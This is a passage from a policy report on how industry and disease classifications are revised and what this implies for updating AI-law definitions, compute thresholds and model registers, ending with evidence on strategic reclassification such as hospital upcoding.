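Canada accepts proposals for revisions at any time. In April 2023, Statistics Canada decided to make its consultation permanent (Statistics Canada, 2023). The cut-off for each five-yearly edition is about a year and a half beforehand, which for the 2027 edition was the end of June 2025.

It can also issue a new version between editions in exceptional circumstances. It did so twice for the 2017 edition, first to change how it classified internet publishing and then to add industries after Canada legalised cannabis for non-medical use. The classification had no suitable place for the newly legal cannabis businesses, and waiting until 2022 would have left them hard to count.

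The permanent consultation has drawn few proposals from outside. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report, North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Canada 2027* describes five, compared with about 100 requests from the agency's own staff or from work with the American and Mexican agencies. Although the consultation is always open, one proposal to restructure the finance sector came in very close to the deadline, and the agency postponed the subject to the next revision.

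Statistics Canada also postponed a review of the subsector that covers data centres. The review had been proposed because of data centres' growing role in AI and cloud computing, but the agency explains that the three countries had not discussed the subject, Canadian research was only beginning, and little time remained. Unless the agency issues an interim version, its industry statistics will use the existing data-centre categories until 2032.

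By the agency's count, almost nine in ten of the proposed Canadian changes for 2027 are what it calls "virtual", including all 29 in the information sector. Virtual changes reword titles, definitions and examples without moving any business to another category. They don't break any data series, so there is little reason to make users wait five years for them.

### ICD-11's continuous updating

The World Health Organization has built this distinction into ICD-11. Anyone can submit a proposal on its website at any time. The organization can add terms to the index continuously and publish more detailed categories once a year, but it changes the categories that countries use for international reporting only every five years and the rules for choosing a cause of death about every ten. The most widely used parts of the classification therefore stay fairly stable despite "continuous" updating.

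Officials can act quickly in an emergency, as they did with the older ICD-10. The World Health Organization assigned a code to COVID-19 in early 2020. American officials had planned to introduce the code for medical billing that October, but moved the date up to 1 April.

| | American NAICS | Canadian NAICS | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people can propose changes | When the office calls for proposals | Any time | Any time |
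| Main structural changes | Every five years | Every five years | Every five years |
| Smaller changes | Mostly with a new edition | Some between editions | Yearly or continuously |
| Urgent changes | No regular route | Interim version | Additions between main revisions |

The main structure of all three classifications is revised every five years. They differ mainly in the changes allowed between revisions, and ICD-11's arrangement best suits a field that changes quickly.

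### How long users take to switch

Statistical programmes can take years to adopt a new edition of a classification. The Census Bureau released its first figures based on 2022 NAICS in January 2024, and expects most of its programmes to adopt that edition by the end of 2027, when the 2027 edition will already be a year old. Two surveys that it conducts only every five years will switch later, the survey of vehicles in 2028 and the Commodity Flow Survey, which tracks shipments of goods, in 2030. The office first asked for views on the 2022 edition in February 2020, so a change suggested then will take ten years to reach the shipment figures.

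Medicine has had longer delays. The World Health Organization's members endorsed ICD-10 in 1990, and the United States adopted it for death statistics in 1999 but for medical billing only on 1 October 2015. For almost 17 years, the country therefore coded deaths and hospital bills under different revisions of the same classification. The government had planned to switch billing in 2013 but postponed the change by a year, and Congress then delayed it by another year.

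The difference probably had much to do with how many organisations had to change at once. A few government offices coded deaths, mostly with the same software. Billing involved hospitals, doctors, insurers and software companies, and a hospital that changed before its insurers did would not have been paid.

Some users never switch to a new version. The US Securities and Exchange Commission still labelled companies by SIC code in its public filing database in 2025, 28 years after NAICS replaced the SIC. Meta, which develops AI models, appears there under computer programming and data processing. The old codes do little harm here because the agency uses them mostly to sort filings and assign them to offices for review.

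Companies could adopt a new compute threshold within months, because at most a few dozen train models near the current ones. But a change to the definition of an "AI system" would affect thousands of businesses, and they would adopt it more slowly, as with a change in medical billing.

### What the 2027 revision would do to federal contracts

The Office of Management and Budget disregards non-statistical uses when it revises NAICS, and Statistics Canada does not support changes made for strictly administrative reasons. But non-statistical uses continue, and merging industry categories for statistical reasons can change which companies may bid for a contract.

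The American government reserves some contracts, called set-asides, for small businesses. Some set-asides are for small businesses owned by women, but only in industries that the Small Business Administration (SBA) lists by NAICS code. SBA's *Eligible NAICS for the Women-Owned Small Business Federal Contracting program* includes 733 industries.

The U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce campaigned against the 2027 proposal during the comment period. By its count, the proposal would merge 46 industries and split two, and 1,639 women-owned firms hold federal contracts in those 48 industries. Statistics Canada describes some of the same mergers in its account of its own 2027 edition, including those of office furniture makers, communications equipment makers, and business and secretarial schools. The chamber's figures and its predictions about contracts are one party's account, and its three main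 complaints are not equally strong.

The first is that small firms would face larger competitors. The chamber states that a merged industry takes the highest size limit among the industries combined. Makers of custom architectural millwork, which now count as small with up to 500 employees, would share a code with office furniture makers, whose limit is 1,100. In training, the revenue limit would rise from $15 million to $20.5 million. The chamber counts nine industries whose limits would rise sharply.

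This could well happen, but SBA's plan to regroup industries may be the cause, rather than the change to NAICS. Schwabe's *SBA Proposed Size Standards* (2026) explains that firms would still register and bid under six-digit codes, but one limit would cover a whole group. The furniture and millwork codes on the chamber's list share their first five digits, so under SBA's plan they would have the same limit even if the statisticians left them separate.

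The chamber's second complaint is that the two codes to be split, including the one that covers event rental, would drop off the list for women-owned firms, with "no automatic transfer and no process to request one". There may be no formal process, but SBA has updated the list after earlier revisions, in its *Women-Owned Small Business Federal Contract Program NAICS Code Updates* (2017) and *Notice of Updated NAICS Codes for Use in the Women Owned Small* (2022). One of the two codes, 516210, covers streaming services and social networks and did not exist before the 2022 edition. SBA must therefore have added it after that revision, and it could add the new codes in the same way.

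The firms still have reason to worry, because nobody has promised them this. The office changing the codes does not run the contracting programme, and the agency that does has not said how it will treat the split industries. SBA could remove the uncertainty by publishing a provisional list of the new codes before the office makes its final decision.

Congress requires a study every five years to find the industries in which women-owned firms are underrepresented in federal contracting. In its last complaint, the chamber argues that such a study cannot identify an industry that has been merged into a larger one. This is correct for figures published by NAICS code, and it affects the long-term case for set-asides. But the Census Bureau notes that it sometimes has to withhold figures for small industries, to protect confidentiality or because the data are poor, and that merging those industries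 can give users more information.

Workplace safety rules also depend on the codes. *Low-Hazard Industries Table of NAICS under the Appropriations Act* (Gilmore, 2026) lists industries with a rate of serious injury and illness below the private-sector average of 1.4 per 100 full-time workers. Being on the list can limit safety inspections of very small employers. Suppose a revision merges two industries of the same size, one with a rate of 1.0 and the other with a rate of 2.2. The combined rate is 1.6, so businesses in the safer industry lose their low-hazard status even though their workplaces haven't changed.

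### Fixed and moving references

A law that uses somebody else's classification has to specify which version applies. It can cite a particular edition, or cite the classification "as amended", so that the law changes whenever the classification does.

Nevada's tax on business revenue uses a fixed reference. In the Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 363C.060* (2019) defines NAICS as the 2012 edition. *NRS 363C.430* taxes publishing, software and data processing (codes 511, 512, 515 and 518) as one category, at 0.253 percent of revenue above $4 million. A software company with $10 million of Nevada revenue owes 0.253 percent of the $6 million above the threshold, or $15,180.

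Codes 511 and 515 no longer exist in the 2022 edition, which renumbered publishing and broadcasting when it dropped the "online" distinction. The Nevada category still covers broadcasting "except on the Internet". Because the law refers to the 2012 edition, the tax still works, and federal revisions to the classification can't change what a Nevada company owes. But a company founded today has to classify itself using the 2012 manual, including the distinction that statisticians have since dropped.

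A law that refers to a fixed edition of a classification also has to use the same edition throughout. Bloomberg Tax's *Nevada Tax Commission Proposes Rules Regarding North American Industry Classification System* (2026) describes a regulation proposed in May, which specifies that the tax regulations use the same edition as the statute. Without such a rule, the regulations and the statute could use different editions and put the same company in different categories.

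SBA instead uses the most recent revision of NAICS for its size limits, but adopts each revision by a separate rule, which gives it time to decide what happens to merged and split industries. It switched to the 2022 codes on 1 October 2022, nine months after the edition began, and its list for women-owned firms took effect on the same day.

The office recommends a compromise in its directive on NAICS. An agency should not use NAICS for regulation or tax until the agency's head has determined that the definitions suit the programme. If a law cites NAICS, the office suggests wording that follows the current version, "subject to such modifications" as the agency considers appropriate. The law then stays up to date by default, and the agency can keep an old category where a new one would do harm.

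| Reference | Who changes the law | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | The legislature | Companies know exactly which text applies | The text goes out of date |
| "As amended" | The body that maintains the classification | Stays current without effort | Duties change for reasons unrelated to the law |
| Latest edition, with agency changes | Both that body and the agency | Stays current, and the agency can prevent harm | The agency may not notice in time |
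| New edition after the agency adopts it | The agency | Allows time for a transition | The agency may delay |

American legislators who write "as amended" face a further difficulty, because courts in some states have held that a legislature gives away its power to make law when it adopts another body's future changes.

The same choice arises when one AI law borrows from another. California could settle how SB 53 treats synthetic data by citing the European Commission's guidelines. If it cited them including any future amendments, officials in Brussels could change which companies have duties in California. If it cited only the July 2025 version, the rule would be clear but might not cover later training methods. California could avoid both problems by citing the July 2025 version and letting a state agency adopt later ones, provided the agency had to decide whether to adopt each change within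 a few months.

New York and Illinois in effect chose fixed references by writing California's figure of 10²⁶ operations into their own statutes. If California changes its threshold, the other two will keep the old one until their legislatures act, and the states will again define "frontier model" differently.

### Who can change the AI thresholds

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and update the criteria for designating individual models.

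The Commission has not used this power to change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ as of December 2026. The Act requires it to make changes "when necessary" but sets no date for reviewing the threshold, so the Commission can leave it unchanged without explaining why. By contrast, the Commission must consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices.

The Act is also unclear about whether this threshold should go up or down. It says that thresholds should reflect the state of the art, which suggests raising this one. But it gives algorithmic improvements as an example of what the Commission should respond to, and those are a reason to lower it.

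The power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. These controls matter because changing a threshold can give a company expensive new duties. Even with them, a threshold can change within about half a year of the Commission's decision, perhaps sooner.

Full legislation can be nearly as fast if lawmakers are in a hurry. The Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act in November 2025, and they entered into force in July 2026. But lawmakers were trying to finish before deadlines that the original Act set for that August, and few bills face such deadlines.

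California sets a deadline for reviewing its definitions but does not give the reviewing agency a comparable power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It then sends its recommendations to the legislature.

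The statute gives the department a fairly clear aim, which is that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies at that frontier. This supports raising the threshold as training runs grow. It gives the department little reason to recommend lowering the threshold to cover models with older abilities that now take less compute to achieve.

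A recommendation also takes a long time to become law. California's legislature usually finishes for the year in the autumn, and ordinary bills take effect the following January. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopted it that year, the threshold would normally apply from 1 January 2028. A bill passed by a two-thirds vote can take effect at once, but that much support is harder to get.

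The EU can change its threshold quickly but has no timetable for reviewing it, while California has a timetable but no fast way to make changes. A better law would require the regulator to review the threshold each year and let it change the number within limits set by the legislature. For example, if the legislature allowed changes of up to a factor of ten without a new bill, companies would know the largest change the regulator could make, and legislators would still decide on anything larger.

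### Why five years is too long

The table uses rates from earlier estimates to show how far a compute threshold can drift between revisions. It assumes that the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year.

| Time since the last revision | Growth in the largest runs | Fall in compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
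| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 25-fold | 9-fold |
| 5 years | 3,125-fold | 243-fold |

Neither rate is likely to hold for exactly five years, but both would have to be several times slower for a five-year cycle to be reasonable. Even if the largest runs grew only 1.5-fold a year, they would grow 7.6-fold over the cycle.

The cut-off for proposals adds to the delay. If AI law had followed Canada's timetable, proposals for a January 2022 edition would have closed in the middle of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The first chance to add a category for general-purpose chatbots would be the next edition, in January 2027.

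Revising thresholds every year has serious drawbacks. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, and a company that designed a model to comply with one threshold may find another in force when it finishes. Annual revision also gives lobbyists a chance every year to influence the threshold. But the regulator could review thresholds annually without changing them each time. It could publish its reasons for keeping a number, and give at least six months' notice when it changed one.

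Different parts of an AI law can also change at different speeds, as they do in ICD-11. The regulator can publish examples and clarifications whenever it has settled a new kind of case. Compute thresholds and counting rules need a yearly review. The definition of an AI system should change much less often, perhaps every four or five years, because many businesses have built their compliance around it and it contains no number that goes out of date.

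### A version record

Applying a changing definition requires knowing which text was in force on a given day. A regulator should therefore publish a single record of every version and never overwrite the old ones. This invented entry shows what the record might contain.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, replacing 1.1 |
| Adopted | 1 October 2027 |
| In force | From 1 April 2028 until replaced |
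| Change | Threshold for outside audits rises from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Aim | Keep audits for models near the frontier |
| Unchanged | Notification and basic tests, still required above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Counting rules | Edition of 1 July 2027 |
| Models covered | 40 under the old version, 16 under the new |
| Models already released | Existing audits end after a final check for dangerous abilities |
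| Laws that cite this definition | Listed, with the version each one uses |
| Next review | 1 October 2028 |

The entry gives separate dates for adoption and taking effect because companies need time between the two. It cites an edition of the counting rules because those can change separately. The list of citing laws would have helped the women-owned firms, because everyone could have seen in advance that splitting a code affected a contracting programme. The regulator should also assess the same models under both versions before a change takes effect, to fill in the count of models covered.

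The rule for models already released needs the most care, because a developer cannot go back and train a model under different rules the way statisticians can recode every business under a new edition. Federal contracting has a useful precedent. Agencies generally judge a firm's size on the date of its offer, so a firm does not lose a contract it has won if it later grows or its size limit changes.

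An AI law could similarly base a developer's pre-release duties on the version of the definition in force when the main training run begins. The developer would then know those duties before paying for the run. Developers would have to record the start date with the regulator, or they would be tempted to claim an earlier one.

Duties that continue after release should follow the current version, with a transition period. The EU did something like this with its rules for general-purpose models. It gave providers two years, until August 2027, to bring models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply into compliance. That is generous for a model that may be obsolete by then. Six months would be enough for most duties, such as reporting serious incidents or writing a summary of risks.

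Some duties cannot apply retrospectively. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone can download and run, it cannot add safeguards to other people's copies. The new version could still require the developer to test the model and warn the regulator of what it finds.

When a threshold rises, released models that fall below it leave the category, so the invented entry includes a final check. The EU AI Act does not specify what would happen to models already on its list if the Commission raised the threshold, though the Commission could keep dangerous ones on the list by designating them.

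Yearly reviews will still miss some sudden changes, so the law should also name events that start an early review:

- A model below the threshold matches the covered models on the regulator's tests for dangerous abilities.
- The number of covered models doubles, or falls below three.
- A training method that the counting rules do not mention accounts for more than a tenth of the compute used for a new model.
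- A serious incident involves a model outside the category.

The regulator can measure the first three from developers' reports and its own tests, although the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The fourth depends on someone reporting the incident. None of these events should change the threshold automatically, because a single surprising test result may be wrong. After each one, the regulator should have to publish a decision within, say, 60 days, even if it decides to keep the definition unchanged.

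## Keeping figures comparable across versions

When a regulator changes a definition, the number of cases in a category can jump even though the cases themselves have not changed. Statisticians call this a series break. It does little harm if its size is known, and the most reliable way to measure it is dual coding, which means classifying the same cases under both the old and new definitions.

### The same deaths under two revisions

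American health statisticians have published dual-coding studies of the ICD since its fifth revision. For the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, Anderson and colleagues compared the codes that 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 received under each revision. For each cause of death, they calculated a preliminary comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

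Septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, accounted for 17,791 of these deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10. Its ratio is 21,258 ÷ 17,791, or 1.1949, so the new revision raised the count by almost 20 percent. The count for viral hepatitis fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Coders no longer need a definitive diagnosis |
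| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and it includes septic shock |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Coders ignore cardiac arrest if the certificate gives a better-defined cause |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | Coders treat it as a consequence of HIV when both are present |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions |

The Alzheimer's ratio comes mostly from a change in how coders classify one phrase. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", ICD-9 coders assigned the death to presenile dementia, while ICD-10 coders assign it to Alzheimer's disease. This change added more than 10,000 deaths to the Alzheimer's count and moved the disease from outside the top ten causes of death in 1996 to eighth place. Chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten, although its count rose by almost 4 percent.

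To compare figures from before and after the change, a user multiplies the old figure by the ratio. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia appeared to fall by 30.7 percent, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982 gives 64,144, so the actual fall was about 0.7 percent.

Wisconsin had an apparent rise of the same kind. Its septicemia deaths went from 317 in 1998 to 376 in 1999, an increase of 19 percent. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* adjusts the earlier figure:

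317 × 1.1949 ≈ 379.

On a comparable basis, deaths fell by three. The department puts the adjusted figure between 375.3 and 382.7 and concludes that there was no substantial change. That range covers only uncertainty about the ratio. A count of this size also varies by chance, typically by about 20 deaths a year, which further supports the conclusion.

### What a ratio can hide

A comparability ratio measures only the net change in the number of deaths assigned to a category. The ratio for all cancers was 1.0068, a net increase of less than 1%, but a substantial number of deaths moved into the category, mostly from pneumonia, while others moved out, mostly to HIV or to growths that may or may not be malignant. A ratio close to 1 would mislead a researcher who wanted to study the same group of patients under both revisions.

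A ratio can also go out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths assigned to presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while deaths assigned to Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. ICD-10 would have put nearly all of both groups under Alzheimer's. The ratio for 1998 was therefore at least (22,725 + 15,672) ÷ 22,725, or 1.69, and Anderson and colleagues thought it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

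The choice of ratio makes a large difference in Wisconsin, where recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose from 513 to 1,169. The department multiplied 513 by the 1996 ratio to get 797, which leaves an increase of 47 percent. A ratio of 1.9 would give 975 and an increase of only 20 percent. More than half of the 47 percent increase may therefore come from using a ratio that was three years old.

National ratios may not suit smaller groups. *Comparability ratio* (2026), a reference page from CDC, the federal public-health agency, warns against assuming that they apply to figures by age, race or sex, because causes of death differ between these groups. They may not suit individual states either. If doctors in one state nearly always wrote "Alzheimer's disease" and doctors in a neighbouring state preferred "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the national ratio would be too high for the first state and too low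 for the second.

A ratio measures the effect of everything that changed between the two codings, including the software. Some of the fall in viral hepatitis came from errors in the new decision tables, which officials planned to correct in the final data for 1999. Finding such errors is a good reason to do a dual-coding study before publishing figures under a new version.

*Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10 to Classification* (Harb, Sinno and colleagues, 2026) compared ICD-10 and ICD-11 for 21,938 hospital deaths in Lebanon in 2022. The share with ill-defined causes rose from 12.7 percent under ICD-10 to 33.5 percent under ICD-11, and the share from cardiovascular disease fell from 33.2 to 14.7 percent. But the study used a different program to select the cause of death under each revision, and the ICD-11 program worked from written descriptions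 instead of the original codes. The definition of an underlying cause had not changed, so much of the difference probably comes from the programs and the quality of the records. Using these figures as comparability ratios for ICD-11 would be a mistake.

### Correspondence tables

A correspondence table lists where cases can move between two versions, and dual coding measures how many do. The table for the fourth and fifth revisions of ISIC took from March to October 2024 to develop, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note on the ISIC, Rev. 4* (2024). It matches every four-digit class in each revision to one or more classes in the other, and gives the type of change and the content that moved.

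In the fourth revision, class 1079 covered makers of food products that had no class of their own, including processors of coffee and tea. Assoumou Ndong (2023), in *Generic Statistical Information Model*, uses this class as an example of a split. The fifth revision gives coffee and tea a new class and leaves everything else where it was, so the table needs two lines:

| Fourth revision | Fifth revision | Content |
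|---|---|---|
| 1079, other food products | 1076, processing of coffee and tea | Coffee and tea |
| 1079, other food products | 1079, other food products | Everything else |

Suppose a country has 500 businesses in the old class. The table shows that every business belongs in 1076 or 1079, but not how many belong in each. If statisticians check the records and find that 60 process coffee or tea, they can split the old total into 60 and 440. They might then apply that 12 percent share to earlier years, but this has the same weakness as an old comparability ratio, because coffee and tea may have been a smaller part of the industry ten years before.

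Only 288 of the 603 entries in the final correspondence table link one old class to one new class, according to Qian's (2024) *Update on the Finalization of ISIC, Rev. 5*. Another 177 are many-to-many, meaning that the old class divides among several new ones and the new class draws on several old ones. For example, growers of chillies and peppers moved from the class for spice crops to the existing class for vegetables.

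The old class for retail sales by mail order or over the internet was split the most widely. Assoumou Ndong's presentation shows its businesses moving to 19 other retail classes, according to what they sell. The old code doesn't record what a business sells, so it can't be used to choose among those classes.

To reclassify a business under a new version, statisticians need facts about the business as well as its old code. The UN Statistics Division's *Practical Cases in ISIC, Rev. 5* (2025) recommends mapping businesses automatically, checking a sample by hand and recording how difficult cases were decided. An online sales platform, for instance, counts as a trader if it owns the goods it sells and as an intermediary if it only connects buyers and sellers. If it does both, its class depends on which activity adds more value. A statistical office that hadn't recorded who owned the goods would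 have to ask the platform.

The fifth revision also reuses some old retail code numbers for different kinds of business, so matching the two editions by number would combine data on unrelated businesses. Reusing names in AI laws creates a similar risk. If a legislature changes the definition of "frontier model" but keeps the term, a chart of "frontier models by year" can mix two different categories without readers noticing. A regulator can prevent this by including the version in the label, as in "frontier model, version 2".

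### The Census Bureau's question about AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked American businesses about AI since September 2023. It originally asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, reports that by this measure 4.6 percent of businesses were using AI in early 2024 and 10 percent by September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3 percent.

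Very little of that jump can have been real growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that AI use rose 3.9 percentage points over the last year of the old series. At that pace, it would have risen about 0.6 points in the two months between the surveys, but the measured increase was 7.3 points.

The new question is better for most purposes. A company that used AI to write its advertisements and do its accounts could truthfully have answered "no" to the old one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that 52 percent of businesses that use AI use it for sales and marketing, and that production is among the least common uses. The old figures had also misled people. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), researchers puzzled over why 35 to 40 percent of workers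 used AI when so few firms seemed to, and some concluded that it was spreading slowly among businesses. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to the wording of the question.

The change in wording broke the continuous series. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. Someone who compared this with the old figures could conclude that AI use had doubled in eight months, when most of the increase came from the new wording. The bureau also stopped publishing a regular figure for how many businesses use AI to make what they sell, a narrower measure that some economists still care about.

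The published series have no period in which the Census Bureau used both wordings. A government shutdown made the break worse. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) shows that the bureau collected no data from 6 October to 16 November 2025 and introduced the new wording on the day collection resumed.

The bureau could still build a rough link from its own records. It divides its sample into six panels and surveys each one every 12 weeks, so the businesses it contacted in late November had received the old question in late August. Comparing answers from businesses that responded both times would show how many changed from "no" to "yes". But some would have started using AI in the meantime, and only about a tenth of businesses respond to the survey.

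A better method would have been to give each wording to a random half of the sample for two weeks. The survey gets about 20,000 responses in that time, so the bureau could have measured the national difference to within about one percentage point, before allowing for the survey's weighting. The bureau would have needed several more rounds to get useful figures for individual industries.

Those industry figures matter because the new wording affected some industries much more than others. Allen finds that the reported rate rose by 47 percent, or 10.6 points, in professional services and by 159 percent, or 7.5 points, in manufacturing. The table compares the approximate rates implied by those increases with the results of multiplying each industry's old rate by the national ratio of 17.3 ÷ 10, or 1.73.

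| Industry | Old question | New question | Old rate × 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 39.0% |

The national ratio is too low for manufacturers, who seem to use AI mostly outside production, and too high for professional firms.

Borrowing a ratio from another survey would have worked even worse. In a European survey that asks about both production and other uses, about five times as many firms report using AI for any purpose as report using it in production. A St. Louis Fed analysis applied that ratio to the American figure of 7 percent for early 2025 and got 34 percent, twice what the new question found. The European survey asks about eight specific technologies, which may prompt more firms to answer "yes".

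### A register that can be reclassified

The two American cases differ in what the original records contain. A death certificate preserves the doctor's own words, so statisticians could recode deaths from 1996 under rules that the country had not yet adopted. A business's "no" from September 2025 does not show whether the business used AI for marketing, so nobody can recode the answer.

A register that recorded only whether each model was a "frontier model" would have the same weakness as the survey. The regulator should store the facts it used to assign the category, so that it can recalculate the category if the definition changes.

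| Attribute | What to store | Which changes this allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount for each stage, the method and the margin of error | A new threshold or counting rule |
| Test results | The score on each task, the test's version, the tools allowed and the number of attempts | A new cut-off or a different mix of tasks |
| Dates | The start and end of the main training run, the release and each major update | A new rule on which version applies |
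| Origin | Any parent models, merged models or earlier versions | A rule on distilled or modified models |
| Developer | Revenue and AI spending for each year, including affiliates | New company tiers |

Test results need the most care, because "passed" or "failed" is as uninformative as the survey's "no". Suppose a model scores 58 on a test with a cut-off of 60, and the cut-off later falls to 50. A regulator that kept the score can reclassify the model, but one that kept only "failed" has to repeat the test, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

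The register also has to include some models outside the category. The study of death certificates covered every cause of death, so it could detect deaths that moved into Alzheimer's disease as well as those that moved out of pneumonia. A register of only covered models would show which models leave under a new definition but not which ones enter. The regulator therefore needs a short record of models somewhat below the threshold, perhaps down to a tenth of it. The American frontier statutes don't cover those models, so a legislature would have to add this duty.

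Developers would have reasonable objections. Legislators set the threshold partly to spare smaller companies, and even a short form would burden them. Detailed compute figures can also reveal how a company trains its models. The regulator can address most of these concerns by limiting the form for smaller models to a few items the developer already has, such as total compute and release date, and by keeping the figures confidential.

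No list of attributes will cover every future definition. If a legislature later decides to base a duty on how many autonomous agents run on a model, older entries in the register will lack that information. The register should list those models' status as "unknown", because treating missing information as a "no" would make the category look smaller in the past than it was. Requiring developers to keep a copy of each major released model for two or three years would let the regulator fill some of these gaps by running new tests, though every copy would have to be protected from theft.

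When a definition changes, the regulator should classify every model in the register under both versions, from before the new version takes effect until about a year afterwards. Only one version would determine a developer's duties at any time. The extra work would be small because the regulator can calculate most results from stored attributes. If the new version comes with a new test, however, the regulator would need to run both the old and new tests on the same models, with the same tools and number of attempts. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of better testing for the effect of the new definition, as a reader of the Lebanese study might.

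A year of dual classification would also show whether the relationship between the versions is changing. The Alzheimer's ratio became outdated within three years, and the mix of AI models changes much faster than the wording of death certificates.

### Why forty models need a list

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators raise that threshold to 3 × 10²⁶, but also add any model above 10²⁵ that scores at least 60 on a test of dangerous abilities. On the day of the change, the old rule covers 40 models. Of these, 18 leave because they are below the new compute threshold and score below 60. Another 6 models enter because of their test scores.

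| | Covered by the new rule | Not covered by the new rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the old rule | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Not covered by the old rule | 6 | – | – |
| Total | 28 | – | – |

If a revised definition removes 18 of a category's 40 models and adds 6 others, the new total is 28 and the comparability ratio is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. The ratio compares only the totals, so it doesn't show how many of the old models are still covered. In this case 22 are, or 55 percent, and more than a fifth of the models in the new category were not in the old one. The ratio would also be 0.70 if the revision removed 12 models and added none, or if it replaced all 40 with 28 others.

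A register of only the models covered by the old rule would have missed the 6 new ones, which had high scores for dangerous abilities. It would have given a total of 22 and a ratio of 0.55.

Health statisticians rely on ratios because they cannot usefully list a million deaths, and because large numbers make the ratios fairly stable. Neither reason applies to 40 models. One model entering or leaving would change the ratio by 0.025, and a single developer with four models near the threshold could change it by 0.10. Wisconsin's health department does not calculate adjusted figures for causes with fewer than 100 deaths in 1998, and few AI categories are likely to contain 100 models soon.

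The ratio would be especially unreliable for earlier years. Suppose the old rule covered 15 models two years before the change. Multiplying by 0.70 gives 10 or 11. But if 13 of those models were below 3 × 10²⁶ and had low test scores, the new rule would have covered only 2 of them. With the stored attributes, the regulator can apply the new rule to each of the 15, and to any smaller models it recorded at the time, and count how many the rule would have covered.

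The regulator should therefore publish the ratio with a list of every model that moved. These invented entries show what the list might contain.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | Old rule | New rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 35 | Covered | Not covered | Below the new compute threshold, with a low score |
| B | 6 × 10²⁵ | 71 | Not covered | Covered | High test score |
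| C | 2.6 × 10²⁶, within 30 percent | 48 | Covered | Unsettled | True compute could be above or below 3 × 10²⁶ |

If a case like model C is unsettled, the new total is a range until the developer provides a better estimate. The public version of the list could leave out the exact compute figures and scores but still give each model's name, its status under each rule and the reason for that status.

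The list matters more in law than it would in statistics. Reclassifying a death from pneumonia to stroke doesn't affect the person who died, but here the developer of model A loses duties and the developer of model B gains them. People who rely on model A may also want to know that its developer no longer has to report incidents. None of them could tell from the ratio of 0.70 whether their model was affected.

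## Detecting and limiting strategic reclassification

A list of reclassified models shows what happened when a regulator changed a definition, but models can also change category because their developers respond to the definition. A company whose model falls into a burdensome category can relabel the model, measure it differently, or change it. Relabelling and remeasuring leave any danger in place. Changing the model may be what the legislature wanted, or it may alter only the property that officials measure.

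AI laws are too new to provide much evidence about these responses, but a good deal is available from hospitals, health insurers, a carmaker and a chip designer.

### Hospitals and the price of a diagnosis

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a fixed price for each admission, based on the patient's "diagnosis-related group". A hospital that records a more serious diagnosis therefore receives more for the same patient. Economists call this practice upcoding.

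*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) examined how hospitals classified patients with pneumonia and respiratory infections. The two are often hard to tell apart, but Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

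Sicker patients could explain part of the increase only if they went mainly to hospitals that changed owners. Patients' health is also unlikely to explain why the share fell after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity had made upcoding riskier. There was some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals with many for-profit competitors upcoded almost as much as those competitors did, so ownership was not the whole explanation.

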